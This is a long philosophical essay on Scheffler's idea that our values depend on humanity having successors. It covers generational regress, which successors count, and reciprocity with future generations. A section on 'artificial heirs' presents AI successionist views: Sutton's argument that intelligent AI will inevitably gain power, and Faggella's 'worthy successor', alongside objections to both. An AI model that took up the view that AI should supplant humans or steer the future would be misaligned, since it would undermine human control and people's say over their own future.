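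Invented scores can illustrate the difference. Suppose that in a world with successors, a life of cancer research scores 90 and a life spent looking after neighbours scores 70, while in a world without successors they score 30 and 60. Someone choosing between these lives should do research in the first world and look after her neighbours in the second, and the best life in the first world is better. If both scores in the world without successors were 40 points higher, at 70 and 100, she should still make the same choice in each world, but the best life would be in the world without successors. We can therefore know how people should respond to having successors, or to having none, without knowing in which world they can live better.

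Greaves compared this to deciding which of two people is better off when they want very different things. The two lives can still be compared to some extent, because parts of them are the same. The researcher does the same work and makes the same finding in either world, but thousands of people recover in one and none in the other. If helping people is part of what makes a life go well, her research adds less to her life in the second world. The comparison becomes difficult if she has given up research in that world and come to care about her neighbours instead.

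Greaves also questioned whether it is healthy to want to be needed. It makes sense to want to help people who will exist anyway, but it is stranger to want people to exist so that there will be somebody to help. A person who depended less on being needed might enjoy the present more. This is a reason not to treat our present dependence on successors as fixed. But this criticism doesn't apply well to the cancer researcher, who wants fewer people to need a cure.

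### If each generation's value depends on the next

Johnston argues that one version of Scheffler's view implies that there was never any value. He thinks that if we need humanity to have a future, we also need that future to contain some worthwhile lives. He would be at least as demoralised by a future in which humans served only as docile food for aliens as by no future. But suppose that human lives can be worthwhile only if worthwhile human lives follow them. Humanity will end, and no worthwhile lives will follow those of the last generation, so their lives are not worthwhile. Then their parents' lives are not worthwhile either, nor their grandparents', and so on back to the first human beings.

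Johnston calls a requirement of this kind a "Ponzi condition", after the fraud that pays earlier investors with later investors' money and fails when no new investors come. He once heard a mother say that people cannot flourish unless their children do. The last people will have no children, so by her rule they will not flourish, and neither will their parents or any generation before them.

A simple formula shows what the regress needs. Let V(n) be the value of the lives of generation *n*, and suppose that

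V(n) = a + d·V(n+1)

Here *a* is the value that a generation's lives have independently of successors, and *d* is the weight that the next generation's value has in its own. Suppose *a* is 40 and *d* is 0.6. The last generation has no successors, so its value is just *a*, or 40. The one before it has 40 + 0.6 × 40 = 64, and the one before that has 40 + 0.6 × 64 = 78.4. The further a generation is from the last, the closer its value is to *a*/(1 − *d*), which is 100. These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured either quantity.

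| Generation | a = 40, d = 0.6 | a = 10, d = 0.9 | a = 0, any d |
|---|---|---|---|
| Last | 40 | 10 | 0 |
| One before the last | 64 | 19 | 0 |
| Two before the last | 78.4 | 27.1 | 0 |
| Ten before the last | 99.6 | 68.6 | 0 |
| Very far from the end | close to 100 | close to 100 | 0 |

The lack of successors at the end makes all earlier lives worthless only if *a* is zero. If lives have any value of their own, depending on successors makes the last generations worse off, but everyone's life keeps some value. The formula also suggests an answer to Wolf. With the first pair of numbers, the last generation loses 60 points out of 100, but people lose less than half a point if the end is ten generations away, and practically nothing if it is billions of years away. So an early end can be a disaster for us even though a distant one is not. How early it must be depends on *d*. With the second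 pair, where people rely much more on their successors, they still lose over 30 points if the end is ten generations away.

When *a* is zero, an endless future would not clearly help, because each generation would get all its value from the next and none would add any of its own. If *d* is 0.6, the formula requires either that each generation's value be two-thirds higher than the previous one's or that everyone's value be zero. If *d* is 1, every generation has the same value, but the formula doesn't determine whether that value is 100, 5 or some other amount.

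Someone might object that successors are a precondition of value, not one ingredient among others. On that view, a dinner has worth only if humanity continues, rather than having some worth of its own to which the future adds 60 per cent. But then the last generation's dinners have no worth, which has the same effect as setting *a* to zero, and the regress follows if the successors' own lives must be worthwhile. Johnston avoids this by denying the precondition. Eating, conversation, music, lovemaking and play bring a joy that does not depend on later people to confirm it. He also mentions helping those in distress and being thankful for what people have already had.

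Scheffler doesn't seem committed to the collapse either. He makes exceptions for friendship and pain relief, and he points out that the absence of successors would itself matter to people in an infertile world, so at least one thing can matter without a human future. Yet he believes that without such a future, the idea of things mattering would lose its "secure place in our conceptual repertoire". That is close to the view Johnston attacks, and the exceptions give Scheffler good reason to withdraw it. His more limited claims about research and traditions don't depend on it.

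Two earlier writers differ on this point. *The Significance of Future Generations* (Altshuler 2020) compares Scheffler with the political thinker Hans Morgenthau, who warned in 1961 that nuclear war would destroy the lasting works through which people hope to outlive themselves. Morgenthau wrote that such works give life *one* of its meanings, which leaves room for others. Simone de Beauvoir, the French existentialist, held that a project can stay meaningful only if other people can take it up and go beyond it. If that were the only source of meaning, the last person alive could not have a meaningful project, and the regress would begin with him. Contemporaries can also take up our projects, which lets Beauvoir delay the regress, but to stop it she would need some projects to be worthwhile even if nobody continues them.

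The formula gives every generation the same *a*, which leaves out at least two things. The last people might be lonely and have nobody to nurse them. If their value were 20 instead of 40, their parents would have 52 and their grandparents 71.2, so a miserable end would hurt the generations near it most. On Timmerman's argument, though, people who knew they had no successors might put more effort into what is valuable now, which would raise their own *a*. If it rose from 40 to 100, they would do as well as anyone, but that would take a remarkable improvement in how they lived.

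### Whether strangers matter more to us than our own survival

Scheffler claims that future strangers matter more to us than our own survival. He infers this from the contrast between our calm about death and the despair in James's novel. Avram Hiller, in *Valuing the "Afterlife"*, calls this inference fallacious. Ordinarily we die and others follow us, whereas in the novel everyone dies and nobody follows. The catastrophe combines both losses, so we cannot infer from it which is worse.

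Hiller illustrates the mistake with a traveller who crosses a desert with a dozen apples, a dozen oranges and no water. Having all the fruit is worth 110 to her, having only the oranges is worth 100, and having none is worth nothing, because she will die. Losing the apples first lowers the value of her supply by 10, and then losing the oranges lowers it by 100. If she had lost the oranges first, the apples would have seemed just as valuable, so it would be wrong to infer that oranges are worth ten times as much as apples. Our own long survival and the arrival of new people might be related in the same way, since either might be enough to keep up our interest in the world.

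To find out, we would have to consider a case that Scheffler leaves out, in which the people now alive go on living for as long as humanity would have lasted, but no more children are born. Hiller imagines that we have both long lives and successors, and a spiteful god makes us give up one. Hiller suspects that most people would keep their own lives and those of the people they love, but treats this as a question for surveys. The answers would need careful interpretation, because someone might give up the long life because she thought it would become boring, not because she cared more about strangers.

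Johnston makes the related objection that something can be necessary for everything we value without mattering more than what we value. Nothing would matter to us without the Big Bang, but nobody cares more about the Big Bang than about her children. He also proposes a more direct test, in which everyone you love is in a prison that a bomb will destroy in an hour. You can save them, but if you do, humanity will end after they have all died natural deaths. He adds that even this test is not quite fair, because the future strangers vastly outnumber the people you love, so a little goodwill towards each stranger could decide your choice. Once he corrects for the numbers, the case is so strange that he does not know what he would choose.

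Scheffler offers his own choice between dying sooner and having humanity survive, or living longer as the only human being on Earth. He would choose the earlier death without hesitation. But he adds that he would also rather die along with everyone else than live on alone, so his choice mainly shows how much he needs company. Niko Kolodny, who edited the book of Scheffler's lectures, suggested a better version, in which the longer life includes other people and humanity ends only when you die, so loneliness could not explain why someone would refuse it.

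Scheffler's main point is that our ability to find things worthwhile depends more on our confidence that humanity will survive than on our confidence that we will. He does not claim that people are generally keener to save humanity than to save themselves. Hiller's argument refutes the ranking of humanity's survival above our own but leaves most of this dependence intact. We are going to die whatever we do, so we are like the traveller whose apples have already gone. She has good reason to look after her oranges, even if she would have been just as content with the apples.

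## Which successors could carry on what people value now

Scheffler's collective afterlife consists of other human beings, but people who rely on it may need something narrower or wider than that. The cancer researcher would get little comfort from learning that the world of 2106 will be full of healthy people who have burned every book on biology. She might be comforted to learn that visitors from another planet will finish her work and use it to treat human patients. What would have to survive for somebody to carry on what we value? There are at least four answers:

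- The community answer: one's own descendants, or the community one belongs to.
- The human answer: human beings, whoever they are.
- The valuing answer: anyone who goes on valuing things, whatever those things are.
- The shared-values answer: anyone who values what we value.

### Valued things and the practice of valuing

In *Preserving the Valued or Preserving Valuing?* (2013), a commentary on Scheffler's lectures, Seana Shiffrin discusses his claim that valuing a thing normally involves wanting it to last. She suggests that doomsday dismays us less because it would destroy particular projects than because it would end the human practice of "acting on reasons and of valuing". She points out that some valuable things have to end, including our own lives. People also come to value different things over time, and although it can be hard to see old values go, this does not dispirit us as doomsday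 does.

Suppose that in the year 3000 ten billion people lead long and happy lives but have dropped all our projects. They build no organs, read no novels and study no Bulgarian military history. They spend their time on things we could not understand. On the human answer and the valuing answer, these people are all the successors we need. The same is true on the community answer if shared descent is enough to make a community, but not if a community also needs a shared way of life. On the shared-values answer, what we value has come to an end, however well these people live.

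Most people would probably still prefer this future to an empty Earth, which counts in favour of Shiffrin's view. But they would want to know why our projects had disappeared. Perhaps cancer research stopped because nobody gets cancer any more, and organ building stopped because players gradually came to prefer another instrument. Or perhaps a government burned the libraries in 2200, and its subjects' descendants lived contentedly without ever finding out what they had lost. Daily life in 3000 could be much the same either way, yet only the second history is disturbing. This fits well with Shiffrin's explanation that the trouble with doomsday is that valuable things go away "for no reason or for bad reasons".

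This suggests a weaker form of the shared-values answer, in which successors must be able to understand why we had our projects but need not continue them. A modern chemist can understand why Isaac Newton spent years on alchemy and still not want to take it up. Shiffrin would find human extinction less troubling if another rational species came after us and "appreciated what we valued and why".

For some projects, though, understanding would not be enough. If an organ builder heard that people in the year 3000 would understand his love of the craft perfectly but never practise it, he would still think the craft had died. He might feel surer that his life's work had been worthwhile, but he also wanted the craft to continue.

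In the opposite case, the things we value survive but no one is left to value them. Hardly anyone would be consoled to know that, after the last human died, machines would go on heating the museums, cleaning the paintings and playing string quartets to empty halls. In describing the usual argument that it matters how long humanity lasts, Trisel (2004) reports that people want others to appreciate the traces they leave, and would not be satisfied if an artwork just sat on a deserted planet. So we seem to care a good deal that valuing continues, even without the things we value now, but hardly at all that those things survive with no one to value them.

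### Whether one's own community has to survive

Johnston asked whether people would sacrifice their "tribe" to guarantee that humanity would last a few more generations. Altshuler doesn't think the answer is obvious. He argues that if our culture died out and another one replaced it, this would look very much like doomsday to us. He notes that Morgenthau, warning Americans about nuclear war in 1961, did not consider how much better things would be if other people eventually resettled the country.

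Tevfik Esenç, the last fluent speaker of Ubykh, a language from the Caucasus, died in Turkey in 1992. Humanity and his family continued, but his sons spoke Turkish, and the language died with him. Most of what survives of it is the work of foreign linguists who recorded him. If anyone carried on his language, even in a reduced form, it was these linguists and not his descendants.

The community answer is right that many projects need people who inherit a way of life, but these people don't have to be relatives. According to notes for a philosophy course from MIT OpenCourseWare (2019), Scheffler thinks taking part in a tradition lets us see ourselves as "custodians" of values for the future. A Korean apprentice in a German organ workshop can be as good a custodian of the craft as the owner's son, and a better one if the son would rather do other work.

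Altshuler recognises that his emphasis on culture could encourage nationalists who fear that immigrants will "swamp" them. He replies that immigration is unlikely to replace a culture. More often, cultures merge gradually, and newcomers can use and build on what earlier inhabitants made. This answers the nationalist fairly, but it would not have helped Esenç, whose language was replaced by one with many more speakers.

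### Whether successors must descend from us

Scheffler thinks that humanity's survival means a chain of generations, each producing the next in the familiar way, though he rejects a purely biological idea of succession and does not care whether his own family line continues. Crocker (2021), in *Is It Future Generations That Are Important?*, doubts that this chain matters as much as Scheffler supposes. Crocker also quotes the philosopher Jonathan Bennett, who wanted the "great biological and spiritual adventure" of human life to continue. Bennett wanted those who continue it to be descended from members of our species, not just similar to us, and he freely called this preference unprincipled.

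We can test whether successors must be our descendants by changing the infertility scenario. Suppose a ship lands in 2090 carrying several thousand fertile humans. Their ancestors left Earth forty thousand years ago, so none of them descends from anyone alive in 2026. They learn our languages, enrol in our universities and reopen the cancer researcher's laboratory, and in 2106 one of them becomes the first patient to recover. The researcher has then got everything she wanted from successors. So has the organ builder, if some of the newcomers learn his trade. A woman who longed for grandchildren has not got what she wanted, because she wanted descendants of her own.

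Crocker makes a similar point with stranger cases. He thinks that people cloned from Egyptian mummies would have the same claim as anyone else on our affection for our own species, despite their very unfamiliar origin. But if aliens abducted the population of Kathmandu or Calgary and raised its descendants in complete ignorance of life on Earth, we might still want to send those descendants parcels, but they would share none of our projects and could not continue any.

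In Crocker's last case, humans have become infertile, and the youngest are in their seventies when aliens crash-land on Earth. The aliens teach themselves human culture, argue with the old people about whether Hamlet was really mad, and help a man called Bob add to his bottle cap collection. Crocker expects the last humans to regret the extinction of their species, but less than if human culture were going to disappear with them.

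These cases show that descent is neither necessary nor sufficient for carrying on most of what we value. They do not refute Bennett, who could watch the aliens perform *Hamlet* beautifully and still be sorry that no humans were in the audience. Scheffler says the collective afterlife matters to us both in its own right and because other things could not keep mattering to us without it. Aliens who learned our culture might do much to support our confidence in those other things, but they could not replace humans for someone who loves humanity for its own sake.

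### Survival through other minds

Altshuler holds that concern for later people is really concern for our own survival. In *Bootstrapping the Afterlife*, he argues that we survive through traces that express who we are, such as children, books and buildings. Leaving traces that don't, such as hair samples, would not satisfy anyone. Michael Slote had earlier dismissed talk of living on through one's works as literally false, since a book is not part of its author.

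Altshuler's reply relies on Derek Parfit's view that a person's survival over time consists of psychological connections, such as remembering an experience or carrying out an intention. Death breaks these direct connections, but less direct ones remain. Other people may remember the dead person, think thoughts influenced by hers, or act on her advice. Altshuler concludes that we can survive in part through later minds. This requires the traces we leave to produce new experiences in somebody, so an author does not survive through a manuscript that nobody reads.

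If this is right, the minds that carry us on need not belong to our descendants, or perhaps even to humans. Altshuler extends the argument to other animals, though he admits that they would be only a weak substitute, because rhinos, for example, would not remember us or respond to us as individuals. But their experiences would result indirectly from ours, and he calls them "the next best thing to an afterlife". He thinks this gives us reason to care more about the species that humanity threatens to destroy.

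The extension to rhinos is unconvincing. Someone who spends her life protecting rhinos presumably wants them to exist, and does not also need to hope that a little of her will survive in them. The same doubt arises about human successors, since a researcher may want people to recover without wanting to live on in their memories. In *The Significance of Future Generations*, Altshuler grants that Scheffler would be right to deny that we care about later people only because we want to be immortal. He also suggests that we survive if later people care about some of the things we care about. That goes too far, because a chess player in 1850 also cared about something that today's players care about, and nobody would say that today's players survived in him.

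The argument is more useful as an account of what some people want. Those who hope to live on in this way need successors who can understand and respond to them. They have no particular reason to insist that these successors be human.

### Artificial heirs

Several AI researchers have proposed successors that are not living things. The idea goes back at least to the roboticist Hans Moravec, who predicted in *Mind Children* (1988) a "postbiological" world in which the human race would give way to "its own artificial progeny". He compared the simple machines of his day to newborns that needed parental care, and expected them to become as complex as humans within a century. In a later talk, *Robots Inherit Human Minds* (1994), he compared the development of robots to evolution, and expected that within about fifty years they would learn like mammals, model the world like primates and eventually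 reason like people.

Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, a method of training machines by reward, gave the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel a four-part argument that such a succession is inevitable:

1. No government or organisation speaks for humanity as a whole, and people do not agree on how to run the world.
2. Researchers will eventually work out how intelligence works.
3. They will not stop at human-level intelligence.
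4. Over time, the most intelligent beings will gain resources and power.

The successors might be AI systems or human beings whom AI has enhanced. Sutton regards their arrival as a great transition in the history of the universe, from things that replicate without understanding themselves to things that intelligent beings design. He thinks we can choose to regard AI systems as our offspring and celebrate their achievements, or to be horrified. In his February 2026 talk *The future of AI*, he recommended meeting the change with "courage, pride, and a sense of adventure". The Schwartz Reisman Institute's *What is the future of AI alignment?* reports that he also argued it would be wrong to treat powerful AI systems as slaves.

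Even if all four steps are right, they show only who will have power. A conqueror can take over a city without caring about anything its people cared about. Calling AI systems our offspring doesn't make them carry on what we value either. Adopting a child is also a choice, but it makes the child part of the family mainly because of the years of shared life that follow. Patel remarked that the Nazis were human too, and that we would not be comfortable handing power to a future generation of Nazis just because they were our kin. He suggested giving AI systems good values, as parents try to do with their children. Sutton doubted that there are universal values to give them, and said that children will always come up with values that seem strange to their parents, but he agreed that change should be voluntary.

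The entrepreneur Daniel Faggella sets a more demanding standard. In a *Wired* report republished by the Center for Genetics and Society, he says that the goal of advanced AI should be a being so powerful and wise that we would be glad to let it decide, for humanity, how life develops from then on. He calls this a "worthy successor", and his podcast series of that name discusses which posthuman intelligences "deserve to steer the future", as he puts it in *Building an AGI to Play the Longest Games*. But we can trust someone's judgement without expecting them to continue our work, as when a village gladly lets a wise outsider decide what to do with its land, knowing that she might flood the valley.

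*Why I am not a successionist* objects to such proposals because the successors would not be our descendants. In its example, chimpanzees raise llamas for meat, and the llamas become clever and morally good, peacefully sterilise the chimpanzees and take over the planet. This seems quite different from the chimpanzees' own descendants gradually becoming something like us. But the lack of descent is only one thing wrong with the llamas' takeover. The llamas also sterilise the chimpanzees without asking them, and show no sign of caring about anything chimpanzees care about. If the chimpanzees had been dying out anyway and the llamas had looked after the last of them, the succession would seem much less sinister. The essay similarly accepts that building a worthy AI successor would be worth trying if human extinction were nearly inevitable.

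Vox's *The people who actually want AI to replace humanity* (2026) calls for a new humanism in reply to the "AI successionists". At a symposium on worthy successors that it describes, Brad Carson, a former member of Congress, protested that AI could simply be a tool that helps people flourish. The organiser, Faggella, told him that this was probably the only room in the country where most people would disagree. But Carson's remark is about what we should choose, and someone who agrees with him can still think that AI systems could carry on our projects if we were gone.

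People can also welcome a better successor without wanting it to replace everything that came before. A contributor to *Alignment and succession*, an online debate, imagines a forest in which wolves and bears never attack people. The contributor would happily see it replace many poorer forests, but not every forest on Earth, because variety has value.

### What an artificial successor would need

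Crocker thinks that whether AI could preserve and extend our culture in the way that matters depends almost entirely on whether artificial consciousness is possible. This is too simple for projects such as medical research, where those who do the work can be different from those it is for. An AI system that felt nothing could still develop the cancer researcher's finding into a treatment, and as long as there were patients to cure, she would have what she wanted. If there were only machines, her explanation of how the tumour escapes the immune system might still interest them, but it could not save anyone from cancer.

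Consciousness is also different from caring. A machine could conceivably have sensations but be indifferent to everything, while another pursued a goal persistently without feeling anything. A machine without feelings could look for tenors when a choir ran short, but it could not be pleased when the choir sang well, so on Scheffler's account of valuing it would not fully value the choir. A philosopher who thinks valuing is only recognising reasons and acting on them might accept the machine as a successor. There is no agreed test for whether a particular machine feels anything.

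| Answer | What an AI system would need | Would it have to be conscious? |
|---|---|---|
| Community | Membership of the community, through a shared way of life and the other members' acceptance; if descent is essential, it could qualify only if making it counted as having a child | Probably, since members share experiences as well as work |
| Human | To be human, which might be possible for an exact copy of a human mind but not for other systems | Probably, since a copy that felt nothing would lack much of what makes human beings matter to us |
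| Valuing | The ability to care about things and respond to reasons, whatever it cared about | Yes, if caring involves feeling |
| Shared values | The same ability, with an understanding of why we valued what we did, and either a commitment to it or good reasons for giving it up | Yes to appreciate our work, but not just to continue it |

Under the shared-values answer, successors would have to do more than obey us perfectly. Beauvoir held that other people can take up our projects only if they are free, so they may also refuse, or use the projects in ways we would dislike. A machine built to perform our string quartets for ever, but unable to ask whether they were any good, would be more like the automatic museum than like an audience.

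By Scheffler's definition, the collective afterlife ends when the last human being dies, but something else might still do for us what later people do. Suppose humanity dies out in 2110 and leaves behind conscious machines that build organs, argue about *Hamlet* and study the researcher's notebooks. On the human answer, everything that mattered about the afterlife is over. On the shared-values answer, the afterlife continues with new members, as it does every century or so when everybody alive is replaced. If the machines were conscious but had no interest in anything we had done, they would still count as replacements on the valuing answer but not on the shared-values answer. If they felt nothing, they would probably not count on any of the four answers, unless valuing requires no feeling.

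In *A good exit*, Handfield argues that the main reasons for prolonging the species will come from the attachments and projects of its last few generations. If so, how much those generations would lose if humanity ended depends on what they were attached to. A mathematician might be content to leave her unsolved problems to machines that enjoyed working on them, but a midwife could hardly feel the same about her work. A developer who regards AI systems as humanity's heirs has to assume that the mathematician's case is more typical.

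## Whether depending on successors makes the relation reciprocal

People who care about research, crafts or communities need successors, and those successors will need a habitable planet and decent institutions. In *Why Worry About Future Generations?* (2018), Scheffler argues that this mutual dependence gives us reasons of reciprocity to care how later people fare. If he is right, later generations benefit us while we are still alive.

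### Scheffler's four kinds of reasons

Most philosophers who write about future generations ask what we owe them. Scheffler asks why they matter to us, and describes four kinds of reasons for caring about them, all of which start from things we already value:

- Reasons of interest: many of our activities would be worth less without successors, so we would lead poorer lives if humanity were about to end.
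- Reasons of love: many people love humanity and want it to flourish, much as they want this for a friend.
- Reasons of valuation: singing, friendship, jokes and acts of kindness would disappear along with human beings, and anyone who values these things wants them to continue.
- Reasons of reciprocity: later people depend on us, and we depend on them.

In their review of Samuel Scheffler's *Why Worry About Future Generations?*, Meijers and Wolters (2020) explain that we depend on later people for the value of what we do, and also emotionally, since the prospect of losing them would distress us. Scheffler admits that later people depend on us in a different way, but he thinks the relation is still mutual because each side is vulnerable to "what the other does or what happens to the other".

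If I depend on what you do, you may be doing me a service, but if I depend only on what happens to you, you may be doing nothing at all. Scheffler expects people who care about reciprocity in their ordinary dealings to care about our dependence on later generations too, though he doesn't claim that this dependence creates a moral debt. He thinks the two relations are similar enough to support that expectation, so we need to know how similar they are.

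### Four marks of ordinary reciprocity

Suppose two neighbours, Ana and Ben, feed each other's cats during holidays. Their arrangement has four features that people normally expect of reciprocity:

1. Each side benefits the other.
2. The benefit comes from something the giver does. Ben has to go round and fill the bowl.
3. Each makes a return because of what he or she has received. Ben feeds Ana's cat partly because she fed his.
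4. Someone can answer a failure to make a return. If Ben never takes his turn, Ana can complain, or stop feeding his cat.

People can depend on each other without exchanging favours. Cormack (2019), in *Contractualism and Intergenerational Justice*, a doctoral thesis at King's College London, gives the example of the United States and the Soviet Union during the nuclear arms race, when each was at the mercy of the other.

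A relation can lack the fourth mark and still be reciprocal. Cormack imagines a diner who gets good service in a restaurant she will never return to. She gains nothing by leaving a tip, and the waiter can do little if she leaves none, but the tip is a fair return for his work. The second mark is harder to do without. If Ana's cat happens to catch the mice in her neighbour Ben's kitchen, Ben is lucky, but Ana hasn't done him a favour.

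We can apply the marks to successors by comparing three imagined versions of the year 2106. In the first, people live well but never look at the cancer researcher's finding. In the second, a team turns it into a treatment because the problem fascinates them. In the third, the team does the same work out of gratitude to her and her contemporaries, who left them laboratories and most of what they know.

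| Mark | Successors merely exist | They continue her work because they like it | They continue it out of gratitude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each side benefits the other | Yes, if having successors makes her life better | Yes, if posthumous benefits are possible | Yes, if posthumous benefits are possible |
| The benefit comes from something the giver does | No, since other people brought them into existence | Yes | Yes |
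| Each makes a return because of what it has received | No | No | Yes |
| Someone can answer a failure to make a return | No | No, since she is dead | No, since she is dead |

Scheffler's argument relies mainly on successors merely existing, and their existence has at most one of the four marks. A baby does not do its parents a favour by being born, however happy it makes them. Scheffler could reply that the researcher needs more than for people to exist in 2106, because her work has its full worth only if somebody uses it. But people who use her work only because they find it interesting are not repaying her.

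The grateful team comes closest to ordinary reciprocity, although its patients benefit most from its work. If a friend gives me a bicycle and I ride it everywhere, he may be delighted, but it isn't clear that I have given him anything. Perhaps I have, if seeing me ride it was all he wanted in return. The researcher wanted a cure, so completing her work seems a fitting response to what she left behind.

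Even so, the grateful team does not give Scheffler what he needs, because he wants to explain why *we* should look after later people, and we act first. We can return a benefit only after we receive it. During our lives we receive mostly confidence, which comes from expecting successors and not from anything they do. What they do for us, such as finishing our work, comes too late for us to return it. People do sometimes give first and trust others to give later. When Ana feeds Ben's cat before her own holiday, she hopes that he will repay her, but she isn't yet repaying him.

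### Whether reciprocity adds anything to interest

In her review of the book, Hilary Greaves describes reasons of reciprocity as an "add-on" to reasons of interest. She attaches little importance to how one classifies the reasons, but her remark raises a difficulty. A smallholder depends on her hens for eggs, and they depend on her for grain. She has a good reason to feed them because she wants eggs, but the fact that the dependence is mutual doesn't give her another reason.

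Reciprocity might give the cancer researcher another reason. A smallholder who cares only about eggs will stop feeding hens that are too old to lay, but one who feels she owes them something for years of eggs will let them end their days in the yard. Similarly, suppose the researcher is ninety and no longer cares about her finding, but remembers that the thought of future patients kept her going for decades. If she votes for an expensive flood barrier because she feels she should do something for them in return, she isn't acting from interest. So Scheffler can say that the two kinds of reasons are different. But it's not clear that hers is a good reason, because the hens laid the eggs, while the future patients did nothing for her to thank them for, even if she is glad that the thought of them helped.

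Greaves also criticises reasons of interest themselves. On the most natural reading they are prudential, meaning we should protect later generations because our own lives go better if we have them. She finds this "somewhat grotesque". The happiness of quadrillions of people may be at stake, yet our reason for helping them would be that we feel better about our lives as we cycle to work or hang out the laundry. Scheffler rejects this reading, saying that we have an interest in later people's survival partly because they already matter to us. Greaves thinks this makes reasons of interest redundant. If later people matter *to us*, reasons of love and valuation already cover the case. If they simply matter, we already have the familiar utilitarian reason that the world goes much better if they exist and flourish.

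The charge of grotesqueness applies only to people who have no other reason. There is nothing grotesque about a father who looks forward to his daughter's company in his old age, unless this is all she means to him. A reason can also be useful even if it depends on others. In *Meaning and Value Across the Generations* (2021), Scheffler worries that a sense of moral duty may not be strong or reliable enough to make people deal with threats such as climate change and nuclear proliferation. He offers the ways later people matter to us as extra motivation. Greaves agrees that people may do more for future generations once they realise how much they already care. This is a good defence of Scheffler's practical aim, but it doesn't show that anyone who helps later people is repaying them.

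Meijers and Wolters find it "a bit elusive" how mutual dependence gives us a reason of reciprocity, especially a non-moral one. Scheffler relies on the resemblance to ordinary cases of reciprocity, but people who return favours may do so partly because they think it would be unfair not to. If so, someone who sees nothing unfair in neglecting posterity might not feel moved to reciprocate either.

Scheffler could answer that some ordinary reciprocity has little to do with morality. Two friends who send each other postcards do so because they enjoy the exchange, and they do nothing wrong if they let the habit lapse. But they enjoy it because each receives cards as well as sending them, and later people will not send us anything. A better comparison might be with climbers on the same rope, who have reason to look after one another before either has done the other a favour. This suggests that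 mutual dependence can be enough to give people such a reason. Still, each climber relies on the other's care, whereas we rely on later people only to exist and perhaps to take an interest in our work.

### A contract between generations

Cormack tries to fill this gap by focusing on how successors behave. He accepts that distributive justice requires mutual benefit, but argues that successors can benefit their predecessors, whose posthumous interests they can advance or set back.

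His example is a curator who spends her life building up a collection of art so that people can enjoy it long after her death. If she learned that somebody would break up the collection and sell it as soon as she died, her life's work might seem pointless to her. Cormack uses such cases to argue for a contract of the kind that Rawls imagined, in which people do not know their own aims:

1. Many people have projects that depend on how later generations treat them.
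2. If these people expected later generations to disregard their projects, they could lose their sense that their plans were worth carrying out, and so their self-respect.
3. Rawls thought that the social conditions for self-respect were perhaps the most important of the goods that everyone needs, whatever his or her aims.
4. The people choosing the principles might turn out to be like the curator, so they want later generations to respect earlier people's projects.
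5. In return, they accept a duty to save. Each generation must leave the next enough to maintain just institutions, and no less than it received.

Janna Thompson considered including interests of this kind in Rawls's contract but decided they were too particular. Cormack avoids this problem because the people in his contract are protecting self-respect, which everybody needs, rather than the curator's collection as such. He also denies that the contract would let the dead rule the living. Suppose the curator's collection consisted of ornaments made from a very rare metal. Melting them down for profit would show her no respect, but doing so for a technology that could save millions of lives would be justified, even though something valuable would still be lost.

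Cormack's contract also covers a first generation that inherits nothing, because that generation has projects too. It has reason to save because it wants later people to respect what it leaves and has an interest in starting a fair practice. This is an advantage over theories that base the duty to save entirely on inheritance.

A generation that doesn't comply poses a harder problem. Cormack borrows Gosseries's comparison of a society to a castle that one group of residents after another occupies. Each group may add its own projects, but must respect the existing ones and leave the castle in as good a condition as it found it. If a group leaves the castle slightly run down, the next can take less trouble over that group's projects, and if it leaves a ruin, the next can disregard them altogether. That would end the practice, but Cormack expects the new residents to repair the castle and begin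 again, because they want their own projects to last.

This gives later people a way to respond to a failure, which Scheffler's account lacks. The response is crude, because it falls on everyone in the negligent group, including a resident who mended the roof every winter while the others feasted. It also comes after they have died, so a hedonist would not count it as a penalty. Whether it would have changed how they behaved is a separate question. Cormack also recognises that it is doubtful whether the scheme is reciprocal at all if the residents of a ruin would save for their successors even though their own predecessors left them nothing. Those residents would not be repaying anybody, though they may still be offering their successors something in the hope of a return.

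The appeal to self-respect has its own weakness, because the curator's self-respect, like the cancer researcher's confidence, depends on what she expects, not on what happens later. If somebody secretly plans to sell the collection after her funeral, she will die just as confident. So the contract seems to require only that later generations have a reputation for respecting the dead. Cormack could answer that they will not keep that reputation for long unless they deserve it. This is probably true of a whole society, but a single sale that nobody hears about would not damage the reputation.

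Cormack also has to deal with policies that do no harm to the next few generations but great harm to people born 150 years from now. He thinks our duties of justice can extend over many centuries, but weaken gradually until we owe the most distant people only the humanitarian concern that we owe to anyone. That seems reasonable as a general view of duties, but it fits awkwardly with his own argument, because the curator may want her collection to last a thousand years. If she has a duty to save for later people because she depends on them, it is unclear why that duty should weaken while she still depends on them.

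### Justice without exchange

Many philosophers have become doubtful about exchanges between generations that never meet, as a 2026 special section of the journal *Global Policy* shows. The editors, Gentile and Sacconi, distinguish two ideas of reciprocity in Rawls's work. Comparative reciprocity means distributing benefits and burdens fairly among people who exchange things. Non-comparative reciprocity means having institutions that let citizens live together as equals who respect each other, whether or not each gets back what they put in. Of the four contributors, only Axel Gosseries defends a comparative account, and it concerns generations whose lives overlap. Elisabetta Galeotti doubts that comparative reciprocity works even between overlapping generations, because the number of births keeps changing. She would instead guarantee people enough at every stage of life.

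The philosopher Tiziana Andina goes furthest in giving up reciprocity between generations that do not overlap. In *Revisiting Ontology to Reshape Transgenerational Justice*, Andina (2026) discusses what she calls transgenerational actions, which outlast the people who begin them. Burying nuclear waste is an example. The people who bury it in 2030 choose the site and have already used the electricity. The people who live nearby in 2300 will have to keep the site sealed, but nobody can ask them whether they agree. Andina points to such asymmetries in what each side knows and can do.

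In *Why we need future generations*, Corvino had used Andina's idea to support direct reciprocity, arguing that we benefit now from expecting later people to continue what we start. Andina concludes the opposite, because she thinks reciprocity regulates cooperation among people who live at the same time, and later people have no part in deciding on transgenerational actions. In *Beyond Rawls*, an earlier chapter published on the website E-IR, she also argues that justice between unequal parties cannot be a matter of compensation, especially when one has power over the other.

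Needing people does not seem to be enough to put us on fair terms with them. A man who builds half a house and sells it to a young couple needs them to finish it if his design is ever to stand, but he may still have cheated them over the foundations. Finishing the house benefits him, but that does not make the terms fair either, because the couple had no say in where he built it.

Andina proposes "vertical justice" within a political community that includes past, present and future people. Past generations act in it through the laws and institutions they have left, and the present generation makes the decisions. Future generations cannot act, but they provide a standard by which the living must judge and justify their actions. A parliament that approves a waste site would need to be able to defend its choice to the people of 2300.

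Andina's proposal has the advantage that we can owe later people something even if they do nothing for us. But she needs to explain why people in 2300 belong to the same political community as people in 2030, much as Dees, in defending Burke, had to say which of the dead were our partners. She also describes future people only as they are for us now, as a standard for our decisions. Once they exist, they will be able to act, and some may finish our work or take care of our trees. This will not give them any power over us, but it does mean that a generation can do things for its predecessors as well as its successors.

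### What we may owe to our contemporaries

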